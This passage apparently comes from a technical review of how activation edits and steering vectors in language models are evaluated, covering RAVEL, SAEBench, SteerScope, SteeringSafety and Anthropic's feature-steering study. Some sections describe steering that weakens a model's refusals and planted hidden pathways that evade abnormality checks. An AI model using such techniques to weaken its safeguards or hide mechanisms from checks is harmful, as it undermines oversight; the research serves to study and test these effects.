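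For each activation, a validation probe gives a probability to every possible value of a property. Canby and colleagues compare two such readings by their total variation distance (TV), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. Completeness measures how close the reading after the edit is to the one the edit aimed for:

completeness = 1 − TV(reading after the edit, goal)

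If the edit should replace singular with plural, the goal is a probability of 1 for plural. If it should remove the property altogether, the goal is an equal probability for each of its k values, and the distance is multiplied by k/(k − 1) so that the score still runs from 0 to 1. Selectivity applies to a property that the edit should leave alone:

selectivity = 1 − TV(reading after the edit, reading before it) / m

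Here m is the largest possible distance between a new reading and the original. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores.

Suppose an edit should make a subject plural, and afterwards the validation probe gives plural a probability of 0.9, so completeness is 0.9. Another probe, for a noun the edit should not affect, gives plural a probability of 0.8 before the edit and 0.6 after it. The distance between the two is 0.2 and could have been at most 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. Reliability is then 2 / (1/0.9 + 1/0.75), or about 0.82.

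### Replacing a property and removing it

Canby and colleagues tested six editing methods on BERT, a 2018 model that fills in missing words. In "the boy with the keys ___ the door", the model should assign a higher probability to "locks" than to "lock". The edits targeted the grammatical number of the subject ("boy"), and the researchers measured selectivity on the number of the noun just before the gap ("keys"). In the final layer, the validation probes correctly identified the subject's number 99.4 percent of the time and the other noun's number 88.4 percent of the time. The table shows each method at the strength that gave its highest reliability.

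| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | replaces the value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | replaces the value, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | replaces the value, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | replaces the value, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | removes the property, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
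| RLACE | removes the property, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Stronger edits were generally more complete but less selective, whichever method was used. The nonlinear methods had the highest reliability in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep had the highest in layers 10 to 12.

The gap between INLP and AlterRep is odd because both use the same classifiers. INLP deletes the directions that the classifiers rely on, while AlterRep pushes the activation across the classifiers' decision boundaries. Canby and colleagues suspect that the problem is removal itself. Replacing singular with plural should give an activation like that of a real sentence, one with "boys" instead of "boy". But every subject in an English sentence has a number, so the validation probes were never trained on activations with number removed and may give a confident reading anyway. Some of the low completeness could therefore come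 from the probes rather than the edits, and the score doesn't show how much.

The figures are now mainly of historical interest, since they describe a small, old model and two properties with two values each. Selectivity was also measured on only one other property, so an edit could have damaged anything else in the activation without lowering its score.

### Moving Paris to Asia

Researchers can also judge an edit to activations by how it affects the rest of the model's computation. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark built on patching, which many papers call an interchange intervention. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes treating the two terms as synonyms.

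The model reads "Paris is in the continent of" and, separately, "Tokyo is a large city". A method under test has to find the part of the activation that holds a city's continent. The researcher copies that part from Tokyo's activation into Paris's, and the model should now answer "Asia". The same swap in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French". For an attribute A, such as the continent, the two scores are

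Cause(A) = share of questions about A that get the second city's answer after the swap

Isolation(A) = share of questions about another attribute that keep the first city's answer, averaged over all the other attributes

and the overall score is their ordinary average, (Cause + Isolation) / 2. RAVEL covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with 23 attributes in all.

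The benchmark's original results are for Llama-2-7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. The table gives percentages for cities and other items that the methods had not seen in training. The harmonic means are calculated here from the Cause and Isolation scores for cities.

| Way of choosing what to swap | All five types | Cities: Cause | Cities: Isolation | Cities: average | Cities: harmonic mean |
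|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 40.5 | – | – | – | – |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 42.2 | 35.2 | 38.7 | 38.4 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 23.7 | 81.9 | 52.8 | 36.8 |
| Linear probe | 48.8 | 46.2 | 51.6 | 48.9 | 48.8 |
| Learned set of neurons (DBM) | 52.2 | 61.0 | 52.6 | 56.8 | 56.5 |
| DBM, also trained for isolation | 53.7 | 59.9 | 63.8 | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| Learned directions (DAS) | 56.5 | 73.0 | 51.3 | 62.1 | 60.3 |
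| DAS, also trained for isolation | 60.1 | 57.1 | 89.8 | 73.4 | 69.8 |

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to adjust a set of directions until swapping them produces the desired answers. Training it to also preserve the other attributes gave the best overall result, but lowered the Cause score for cities from 73.0 to 57.1.

If one number has to rank the methods, the harmonic mean of Cause and Isolation is a better choice than the ordinary average. An edit that does nothing gets 0 for Cause and 100 for Isolation, so its harmonic mean is 0, but its ordinary average is 50, and several methods in the table score less than that overall. For cities, the sparse autoencoder beats the linear probe on the ordinary average but falls well behind on the harmonic mean, because it so rarely changes the answer it should. On verbs it has not seen, even the best method scores 90.2 for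 Isolation but only 8.8 for Cause, which gives an ordinary average of 49.5 and a harmonic mean of 16.

Some attributes were hard to separate with any method, notably country from language and latitude from longitude. RAVEL counts any such spillover as a failure, even where it would make sense. When a swap changes a city's country from France to Japan, the Isolation score is higher if the model still places the city in Europe. That is reasonable when testing whether a model stores two attributes separately, but a benchmark for knowledge editing would count the change of continent as an expected ripple effect.

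### Sparse autoencoders since RAVEL

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept, which would make precise edits easy. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 sparse autoencoders and evaluated them mostly on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Their version of the RAVEL test learns which features to copy from one activation to another, for example from the model's activation for Tokyo to its activation for Paris.

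Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow concepts together, did best on this test at the usual levels of sparsity. They were slightly worse than some rivals at reconstructing activations, the measure that developers had mostly tried to improve. RAVEL scores were also higher for autoencoders with more than 400 active features, although researchers normally use between 20 and 200. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that when fewer features are active, each one has to represent several concepts.

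Changing a few features can alter a model's answer even if the concept involves many more. SAEBench therefore adds tests that set features to zero and check the result with probes. One test zeroes the features most relevant to one class at a time and measures how much accuracy each class's probe loses. Ideally, only the matching probe gets worse. A second test removes features for a misleading cue, such as gender, from a classifier meant to detect professions. Larger dictionaries worsened results on this second test for most autoencoder designs but generally improved them for Matryoshka autoencoders. Karvonen and colleagues chose not to combine SAEBench's eight measures into one score because any weighting would be arbitrary and would hide such trade-offs.

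### Information that the model ignores

A probe can find information that doesn't affect the model's behaviour. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a toy network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values (h1, h2, h3) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2 · h2 + h3, which equals x. A probe could read x from h1 perfectly, and an edit to h1 could score 1.0 on completeness, even though the output doesn't depend on h1.

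Canby and colleagues partly address this worry. They passed the edited final-layer activations to BERT's output stage and found that more complete edits generally changed its choice of verb more. Under most settings of AlterRep, BERT's accuracy fell from 98.6 percent to nearly zero. So the probes were measuring something closely tied to what BERT uses, at least in that layer. The result doesn't give the same assurance about selectivity, because a probe for the other noun might track information that BERT doesn't use and miss a change that matters.

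### Activations that no input produces

An edit can also create an activation that no text would produce. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that patching individual coordinates often enough makes this almost unavoidable. Suppose a model's normal activations fill a circle of radius 1, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Replacing the second coordinate of (1, 0) with that of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. The researchers also found that three common techniques moved activations away from their normal distribution: adding average differences, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, and DAS.

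The shift is harmless for many purposes if it doesn't affect later layers. Grant and colleagues illustrate the harmful case with a small network that adds up the outputs of three units and chooses class A if the total is above zero. Normal class-A inputs activate unit 1 or unit 2 but never unit 3, and class-B inputs activate none of them. The usual steering vector is the difference between the two classes' average activations. Adding it makes the network classify both class-B inputs as class A. For one of them, only unit 3 is active after the edit, so the network gives the intended answer through a unit that normal inputs never activate.

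Such a route can cause side effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, a context signal normally has to reach 1 to produce a third class, C. After the edit, any signal above 0.75 is enough, so a test with a weaker signal would miss the side effect.

Grant and colleagues reduced the shift by training distributed alignment search (DAS) with a penalty that keeps patched activations close to averages of normal ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the shift without lowering accuracy. They point out that a smaller shift doesn't guarantee that the edit avoids hidden routes.

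### Patches that work for the wrong reason

Makelov and colleagues used their toy network to show how a search for the right direction can find a misleading one. Suppose we patch from an input of 5, with hidden values (5, 0, 5), into an input of 1, with hidden values (1, 0, 1). Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0) copies the sum h1 + h2, which is 5, and keeps the old difference h1 − h2, which is 1. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output, 2h2 + h3, is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. Copying h3 would give the same output, but this patch leaves h3 unchanged. Instead, it carries information from h1, which doesn't affect the output, into h2, which is normally 0.

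Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small. Each test sentence mentions two people, such as Mary and John, and stops before naming the person John gives something to. The model should answer "Mary". They used DAS to find directions in layer 8 that seemed to encode the order of the names, and patched them so that the model would prefer "John". To check each direction, they removed the part that the next matrix cancels out and patched again. If the direction is sound, most of the effect should remain. A reduction of more than 100 percent in the model's preference for the correct name means that it prefers the wrong name on average.

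| Patched part of GPT-2 | Reduction in the logit gap between the names | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in it | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the cancelled part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the cancelled part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The residual-stream direction passes the check, but the feed-forward direction fails it. The feed-forward direction's large effect is also suspicious, because replacing the whole activation has almost no effect.

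Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such cases as facts about how networks represent information. They note that the feed-forward patch flipped only 4.2 percent of answers and take this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share this signal, so halving the gap with one of them is a substantial effect. A related experiment on factual recall was weaker because, as Wu and colleagues point out, it trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts, so the direction probably wouldn't work for others.

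Wu and colleagues also argue that the check rejects sound directions. In the toy network, they remove the cancelled part from h3, the direction everyone agrees is sound, and the patched output falls from 5 to 1.8. But the output falls only if the remaining vector keeps its reduced length. When Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1, the output returns to 5. Rescaling also gives an output of 5 for the misleading direction, because only one direction can affect this network's single output. The toy example therefore can't show whether the check works. The check is more informative in GPT-2's feed-forward layer, where hundreds of directions affect the output.

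### Planting hidden routes

The dispute was hard to settle because nobody knows which routes a real model normally uses. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided this problem by adding hidden pathways to four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stay inactive on every test prompt, so the models behave as before. Switching them off after an edit shows whether the edit needed them. The tasks were choosing a verb to match its subject and choosing "he" or "she".

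Measuring how far an edited activation lies from normal ones did not reveal the false successes. Liu and Chen score each measure by how often it ranks a false success as more abnormal than a genuine one, so guessing would give 0.5. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46. The false successes tended to be closer to normal activations than the genuine successes were, perhaps because a hidden pathway lets a small change alter the model's decision.

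A better test forces each neuron in later layers back into the range it has on normal prompts with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, it scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. A more elaborate version did better in most of these cases, but no version worked reliably.

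Edits found by training are especially prone to this problem. On the pronoun task, 81 to 100 percent of DAS's successful edits depended mainly on a pathway of the more detectable kind when one was available. On the verb task, the share was at most 7 percent in GPT-2 but 47 to 76 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. In GPT-2, penalizing abnormal activity in later layers cut the share on the pronoun task from nearly all to under 5 percent, with a modest loss of successful edits.

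To check whether ordinary models have such pathways, Liu and Chen applied the neuron-range test to the unmodified models. It flagged at most 0.8 percent of successful standard edits. But when they barred DAS from the most obvious directions in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent of its successes on the verb task depended on neurons outside their normal range. Nobody can confirm that these successes were false, because the model had no planted pathway. The low rate elsewhere is evidence only against pathways that the test can detect. With planted pathways, the test caught between 80 and 94 percent of false successes when individual neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6 percent when they did not.

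## Testing steering on other abilities, related behaviours and new conditions

A steering vector that stays on affects every answer, including those unrelated to the behaviour its designer wanted to change. Developers therefore need to test what the steered model does as well as inspect its activations. Goyal and Daumé divide such tests into three levels.

General specificity means that the model still writes fluently and does well on unrelated tasks. Control specificity means that behaviours closely related to the target stay as they were. Robust specificity means that those related behaviours also stay intact when conditions change, for example when the prompt contains misleading text. Each result is a difference,

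Δ = m(steered model) − m(original model)

where m is a score for which higher is better, so a negative Δ means damage.

The second level follows the same reasoning as CounterFact's neighbour prompts, that the behaviours most like the target are the most likely to break. Goyal and Daumé reviewed twelve earlier steering methods and benchmarks. Eight included some test of fluency or general performance, but only two included a test of related behaviours, one of them partial, and none included a test of those behaviours under changed conditions.

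### Following the supplied context

Many applications put a document in the prompt and rely on the model to use it, even where it contradicts what the model learned in training. Goyal and Daumé steered four models to do this more reliably. One of their questions is who won the US college basketball championship in 1994. The true answer is the Arkansas Razorbacks, but the supplied context names the Duke Blue Devils, so the steered model should answer "Duke". It should still answer "Arkansas" if there is no context, or if the context is irrelevant and mentions only that the Kentucky Wildcats won in 1996.

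The experiment compared five methods, including the difference of averages (DiffMean), vectors learned by training, and partial orthogonalization, which removes a direction instead of adding one. The training set of 256 examples included questions without any context, paired with their true answers, so that the methods could preserve that behaviour. Each test used 500 questions and counted exact matches with the expected answer. The table gives the percentage before steering, then the range across the five methods.

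| Model | Contradictory context: follows it | No context: true answer | Irrelevant context: true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 35 → 52–57 | 49 → 43–52 | 46 → 21–25 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 55 → 76–82 | 42 → 39–47 | 25 → 1–8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 52 → 60–67 | 32 → 25–32 | 22 → 4–8 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 55 → 63–69 | 18 → 14–20 | 14 → 1–4 |

Every method improved the target behaviour in every model, and answers without context changed little. But when the context was irrelevant, the share of true answers fell by about half in the largest model and by more than 60 percent in the others. Before steering, irrelevant context had barely lowered the larger Llama's share of true answers (46 percent, compared with 49 percent without context), so steering introduced most of this weakness.

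Steering mostly preserved general abilities, with some exceptions. On the larger Llama, the supervised steering vector, which is trained to make the desired answers more likely, improved the target behaviour by 22 points but cut accuracy by 27 points on MMLU and 17 on grade-school maths. ReFT-r1, another learned method, produced the same improvement and changed each accuracy score by no more than 3 points.

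The training data probably explain part of the trouble with irrelevant context. Every context in the training examples answered its question, so the examples could not teach the model to ignore useless passages. It is also not entirely clear how bad the damage is, because the scoring counts both "the passage doesn't say" and "Kentucky" as failures, though someone who wants answers only from supplied documents might prefer the first reply.

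Goyal and Daumé's other experiment, on refusals, had the same pattern, with little damage under ordinary conditions and much more under changed ones.

### Scoring each response as a whole

Testing at several levels produces several averages, which can't show whether the same responses succeed at every level. Suppose half of a model's steered responses show the intended behaviour but are gibberish, while the other half are fluent but don't show the behaviour. The model averages 50 percent on both behaviour and fluency. A second model would have the same averages if half its responses passed both tests and half failed both, but only the second model produces usable responses.

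*Beyond Accuracy* avoids the problem with a joint accuracy measure, which checks each response for both a correct answer and the right language. The experiment tested 37 versions of an edit to Qwen2.5-7B on 250 grade-school maths problems in eleven languages. Most versions weaken language-related directions in the middle layers and strengthen them near the output. The table shows three results, in percent.

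| Setting | Correct | In the problem's language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 62.80 | 99.82 | 62.62 |
| Edit with the highest accuracy (ten directions) | 65.75 | 80.58 | 53.82 |
| Edit with the highest joint accuracy (one direction) | 64.47 | 99.31 | 64.22 |

The first two scores in the middle row show only that between 46.33 and 65.75 percent of responses met both conditions. The unedited model's 62.62 percent lies inside that range, so the separate averages don't settle whether the edit helped. Checking each response for both conditions shows that the edit lowered the share by nearly nine percentage points.

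Twelve of the 37 edits raised accuracy, but only three raised joint accuracy. The best of these gained 1.6 points, but the researchers picked it and tested it on the same problems, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

Changing only the prompt produced much the same trade-off. The researchers left each problem in its own language but put the worked examples and the cue for the answer into English. Across nine languages, Qwen2.5's accuracy rose by 1.8 points while joint accuracy fell by 40.5. A small gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an edit has removed an obstacle to reasoning, since the model may just be answering in a language in which it performs better. The drift was also avoidable, since joint accuracy returned to about its original level when the researchers explicitly asked another model, GLM-Z1, to answer in the problem's language.

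### Inputs that move the wrong way

Scores joined within each response are still averaged over inputs, and one steering vector can have opposite effects on different inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, using 40 multiple-choice datasets and two chat models. For each question, they took the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. They repeated this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the differences. The slope of that line is the question's steerability. If the difference falls from 1.0 to 0.5 as the strength goes from 0 to 1, the slope is −0.5, which means the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour on that question.

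In several datasets, almost half the inputs had negative slopes. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found a similar pattern with Llama-2-7B on 36 datasets. They built vectors from seven styles of training prompt, and each style had a positive effect on average. But steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all inputs, and this share ranged from 3 to 50 percent across datasets.

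Steering in the wrong direction doesn't always change the answer. If the preferred option leads by 5 logits and steering reduces the lead to 4.5, the model still chooses that option. These figures therefore overstate how often steering visibly backfires in such tests, though they are a fair measure of how unevenly it acts.

Some of the unevenness comes from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues found that some vectors worked better when the desired answer was labelled "A" and others when it was labelled "B", even though they had balanced the labels in the training data. These vectors may partly encode the layout of a multiple-choice question instead of the behaviour. They also changed the instructions in the prompt after building the vectors. Vectors that worked well under the original prompt usually still worked, but the effect was weaker on average and carried over poorly for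 several behaviours.

The training activations can help predict whether steering will be reliable. Braun and colleagues found that steering was more reliable when the activation differences pointed in similar directions across pairs of training examples, and when examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the steering vector. In a later thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple an approximation for many behaviours.

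*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports a more extreme failure, in which the usual difference-of-averages vector steered the model away from the intended behaviour at most layers on three of four tasks. An ordinary efficacy test would catch a vector that is wrong on average, but would miss one that steers two thirds of inputs the right way and the rest the wrong way. Developers should therefore report the share of inputs that move the wrong way alongside the mean effect.

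### AxBench and the case for prompting

Steering also has to compete with easier methods, such as asking for the behaviour in the prompt or fine-tuning the model on examples of it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering, prompting and fine-tuning on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. The task was to work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to ordinary instructions.

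Another language model graded each response 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it related to the instruction and how fluent it was. AxBench's combined score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, calculated for each response before averaging, so a response with a zero on any of them scores zero. Prompting scored highest, followed by fine-tuning. Steering generally scored lower than both, although ReFT-r1 was competitive. Steering with features from sparse autoencoders scored poorly.

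In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut the finding about sparse autoencoders. They argue that many of the features had poor labels, and they relabelled them using question-and-answer posts from Stack Exchange that people had tagged by topic. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature. The features then scored close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only small added matrices, but below prompting. Their procedure kept only the features that best matched a label and seemed able to affect the output, so the result applies only to those features, and a developer with a particular concept in mind may not find one for it.

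AxBench checks little beyond fluency and relevance. Goyal and Daumé add that its goal is peculiar, since the model is supposed to include the concept even where it makes no sense, which leaves it unclear what else the edit should preserve.

### SteerScope's eleven measures of damage

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) presents SteerScope, a benchmark that tests for side effects much more widely. It covers 23 methods on the same two sizes of Gemma 2: 19 that steer activations, two forms of prompting, LoRA and ordinary fine-tuning. It has 500 AxBench-style target concepts and 15 metrics.

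| Group | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Efficacy | expression of the concept |
| Language quality | fluency |
| Abilities | relevance to the instruction; obeying precise instructions (IFEval); knowledge (MMLU); language understanding (SuperGLUE); mathematics (MATH) |
| Safety and reliability | harmful requests answered; harmless requests refused; social bias in ambiguous questions; social bias in clear questions; truthfulness (TruthfulQA) |
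| New conditions | share of the effect that survives in other languages |
| Dependence on data | effect of having fewer training examples; effect of having different ones |

The eleven metrics in the second, third and fourth rows measure side effects. For each of them, the damage at a given steering strength is

d = (score without steering − score with steering) / range of the metric

with the sign reversed for metrics where lower is better. The composite side effect is the plain average,

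composite = (d1 + d2 + … + d11) / 11

Suppose fluency falls from 1.9 to 1.5 on its scale of 0 to 2, so d = 0.2, and MMLU accuracy falls from 0.60 to 0.55, so d = 0.05. If nothing else changes, the composite is 0.25/11, or about 0.023. Because the composite is an average, it can be small even when one or two metrics fall sharply, and improvements on some metrics offset damage on others.

Earlier benchmarks often compared methods at one strength each. Yang and colleagues instead ran most steering methods at 14 strengths and plotted a curve of concept expression against the composite side effect for each method. Concept expression and side effects generally rose together. One of the most effective methods, A-PSR, adds learned vectors at every layer and adjusts their strength for each token. At the strength with the best AxBench score, it raised concept expression by 1.20 points out of 2 on the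 smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

On both models, any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused larger composite side effects. The prompt was a short instruction that another language model wrote for each concept. Steering methods that learn from the model's outputs during training generally had better trade-offs than methods such as DiffMean, which calculate a direction directly from activations.

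Weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated tests. On the smaller model, some methods raised MMLU accuracy slightly, and reversing the vector removed the gain or turned it into a loss. The gain seems to depend on the concept being steered, because any small disturbance would have a similar effect in both directions. This fits the finding in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) that steering one behaviour commonly changes others.

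### Prompts in other languages

Yang and colleagues then fixed each method's strength and gave the models the same instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Retention is the average gain in combined AxBench score across these languages divided by the gain in English. The table shows six methods on the 9-billion-parameter model, with the English result first in each cell. HyperSteer uses a second network to generate a vector from a description of the concept, and the linear probe method steers along a classifier's weights.

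| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Gain in combined score | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.08 → 1.08 | 0.04 → 0.08 | 1.03 → 0.98 | 95% |
| A-PSR | 1.41 → 1.42 | 0.20 → 0.27 | 1.18 → 1.13 | 96% |
| LoRA | 0.82 → 0.99 | 0.19 → 0.51 | 0.69 → 0.65 | 94% |
| HyperSteer | 1.25 → 1.32 | 0.44 → 0.82 | 0.91 → 0.70 | 76% |
| DiffMean | 0.46 → 0.54 | 0.38 → 0.67 | 0.35 → 0.30 | 88% |
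| Linear probe | 0.23 → 0.35 | 0.15 → 0.35 | 0.21 → 0.26 | 123% |

With HyperSteer, the model expressed the intended concept slightly more in the new languages than in English, but the side effect, a loss of relevance, nearly doubled. This resembles what happened with irrelevant context in Goyal and Daumé's experiment. In both cases, a test of the intended effect alone would have looked reassuring.

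Retention is a ratio, so a high figure does not necessarily mean a large gain. The linear probe has the highest retention in the table, but its gain in the new languages is about a quarter of prompting's. On the smaller model, prompting retained all of its effect, A-PSR 92 percent and DiffMean 46 percent.

### How well the result for prompting holds up

Yang and colleagues' main result is a trade-off between A-PSR and prompting. In English, A-PSR has a higher combined score than prompting on both models, so it would rank first on AxBench's terms. Counting all eleven side effects does not reverse that order, but it shows that A-PSR does more damage than prompting as well as having more of the intended effect.

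The composite gives every side effect the same weight, which few developers would choose. To see whether this matters, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights and checked how often another method beat prompting on both efficacy and side effects. When all sets of weights were equally likely, another method did so in less than 0.2 percent of draws on either model. When the draws put most of the weight on a few metrics, the figure rose to 11 percent on the smaller model and 8 percent on the larger. A developer who cares about only one or two kinds of damage might therefore find something better than prompting. Changing the weights can't account for damage that the eleven metrics don't measure.

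Finding the same result on two models is limited evidence that it generalises, because both are small, date from 2024 and belong to the same family. Yang and colleagues applied most of the steering methods at layer 20 in each, which is 77 percent of the way through the smaller model but 48 percent through the larger, so differences between the two can't be attributed to size alone. Larger models may well follow a steering prompt better, but they may also respond better to steering, and these experiments don't show which improves faster with size.

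The use of AI judges is less of a concern for side effects than for efficacy. GPT-4o-mini graded concept expression, relevance and fluency, and a Llama model judged the responses to harmful and harmless requests. The other seven side-effect metrics don't need a judge. For the three grades, Yang and colleagues rely on a check from AxBench, which covered only six methods and had five people each grade 30 responses. The judge's grades correlated at 0.58 with the human grades, which correlated at 0.57 with each other. The judge's grades therefore match a person's about as well as another person's do, which is only moderately. Random errors largely cancel over thousands of responses, but a consistent bias towards the style of prompted text would not, and a check this small might not reveal one.

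The task probably favours prompting. As Jørgensen and Hansen point out, these models were trained to follow instructions, and "mention baseball" is an easy instruction to write. That is a good reason to use a prompt when one will do. The comparison is weaker evidence about behaviours that are hard to describe in words, where the result could be different.

Prompting also needs no training examples. In a separate test with 24 examples per concept instead of 144, prompting's gain in the combined score on the larger model was 1.06, compared with 0.91 for A-PSR. DiffMean and HyperSteer kept a larger share of their effect with little data, though DiffMean's effect was much smaller to begin with.

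Steering still has the advantage that developers can adjust its strength. Prompts give only rough control over how strong an effect is, while a steering curve lets a developer choose a strength that keeps the damage acceptable. This is most useful when the effect has to be strong. In SteerScope, a blunter prompt that told the model to include the concept even if it made no sense raised concept expression by 1.45 points on the larger model in English and lowered relevance by 0.51. A-PSR raised concept expression by nearly as much, 1.41 points, and lowered relevance by 0.20, though its output was slightly less fluent.

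## How steering one behaviour changes others

A composite score such as SteerScope's measures the total damage from a steering vector, but doesn't show which behaviours changed or in which direction. A developer who steers a model to be warmer needs to know whether to check its refusals, its accuracy or its political opinions. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure how steering one behaviour affects others.

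### Bias features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's researchers had already used a sparse autoencoder to find millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose 29, most of them related to social bias or political ideology, and added each to the residual stream at strengths from −20 to 20. They then tested the steered models with multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, medical research, social bias and political opinion.

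For all 29 features, accuracy on MMLU changed little at steering strengths between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The model also went off topic. Given a sentence about a nurse to complete, with a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" at strength 12, it wrote about women in primary-school teaching.

Side effects also appeared inside the usable range. Raising the same feature from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10 percent and its age bias score by 13 percent. A feature labelled "pro-life" raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 points, but also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points. A feature about immigrants taking jobs raised the anti-immigration share by only 3.9 points. Anthropic points out that a feature's label describes the texts in which the feature is active, which may not match how turning it up changes the model's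 behaviour.

Like steering, prompting can link a model's answers on abortion and immigration. In *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, Durmus and colleagues (2024) found that a model chose anti-immigration answers 51 percent of the time when told that it generally opposed abortion, compared with 16 percent when told that it generally supported abortion rights. The model had probably learned that people who hold one opinion often hold the other. But the link isn't simple, because more strongly worded prompts reduced the gap from 35 points to about 8.

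Some side effects were beneficial. Features for neutrality and for presenting multiple perspectives reduced bias scores in all nine categories of the BBQ benchmark, and the multiple-perspectives feature did so without lowering accuracy. All of these results are noisy, because the researchers estimated each answer's probability from only ten samples per question.

### Nine areas of safety

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) looked for such links across a wider range of safety-related behaviours. They released the benchmark in 2025 and published it at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. It combines 18 datasets in nine areas, and the researchers steered five of them.

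| Area | What the tests cover | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | whether the model complies with harmful requests | yes |
| Explicit bias | agreement with toxic statements about social groups | yes |
| Implicit bias | stereotyped answers to questions about people | yes |
| Intrinsic hallucination | answers that the supplied text contradicts or doesn't support | yes |
| Extrinsic hallucination | invented facts when there is no supplied text | yes |
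| Social behaviours | sycophancy, favouring brands, posing as human, prolonging conversations | no |
| Reasoning | school science and expert-level questions | no |
| Epistemic integrity | common misconceptions, and changing a text's meaning while rewording it | no |
| Normative judgment | everyday moral dilemmas and political statements | no |

The experiments applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The steering was meant to reduce bias and hallucination, and to weaken refusal as a test of how robust the models' safeguards are.

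Each score y runs from 0 to 1. Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved, averaged over the datasets in the steered area:

effectiveness = average of (y_steered − y) / (1 − y)

Entanglement measures the changes in the n datasets from all other areas:

entanglement = √( (1/n) · Σ (y_steered − y)² )

Suppose steering changes three other scores by +0.02, −0.02 and −0.20. Entanglement is √((0.0004 + 0.0004 + 0.04)/3), or about 0.12, while the average size of the changes is 0.08. Squaring gives the large change more weight. It also stops gains and losses from cancelling, so an accidental improvement counts as much as a decline of the same size. Treating them equally is right for measuring fidelity, though a developer would also want to know which changes were harmful.

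Social behaviours and normative judgment changed most, with average entanglement above 10 percent on Llama and about 5 percent on the other two models. Entanglement for reasoning stayed below 2 percent in every case. A developer who checked a steered model only on reasoning benchmarks would have missed most of the side effects.

The worst cases were far above these averages. Scores for social behaviours fell by as much as 76 percent, and weakening refusals lowered scores on moral dilemmas by up to 26 percent. Steering against hallucination shifted answers to political statements by up to 25 percent to the right or 28 percent to the left. Steering against intrinsic hallucination moved Gemma left and Llama right, so anyone who tested only one of them would have expected the other to shift in the wrong direction.

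Side effects also depended on how the researchers made the vector. On Llama, two methods reduced extrinsic hallucination, but one also reduced intrinsic hallucination and the other made it worse. Developers therefore can't predict what else will change from the intended behaviour alone.

In the standard setting, Siu and colleagues rejected any vector that moved the model's next-token distribution on ordinary instructions by more than 0.1 nats of KL divergence. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. But the vectors that passed the filter still produced the averages above, so a low divergence on ordinary prompts doesn't rule out large changes on sensitive ones.

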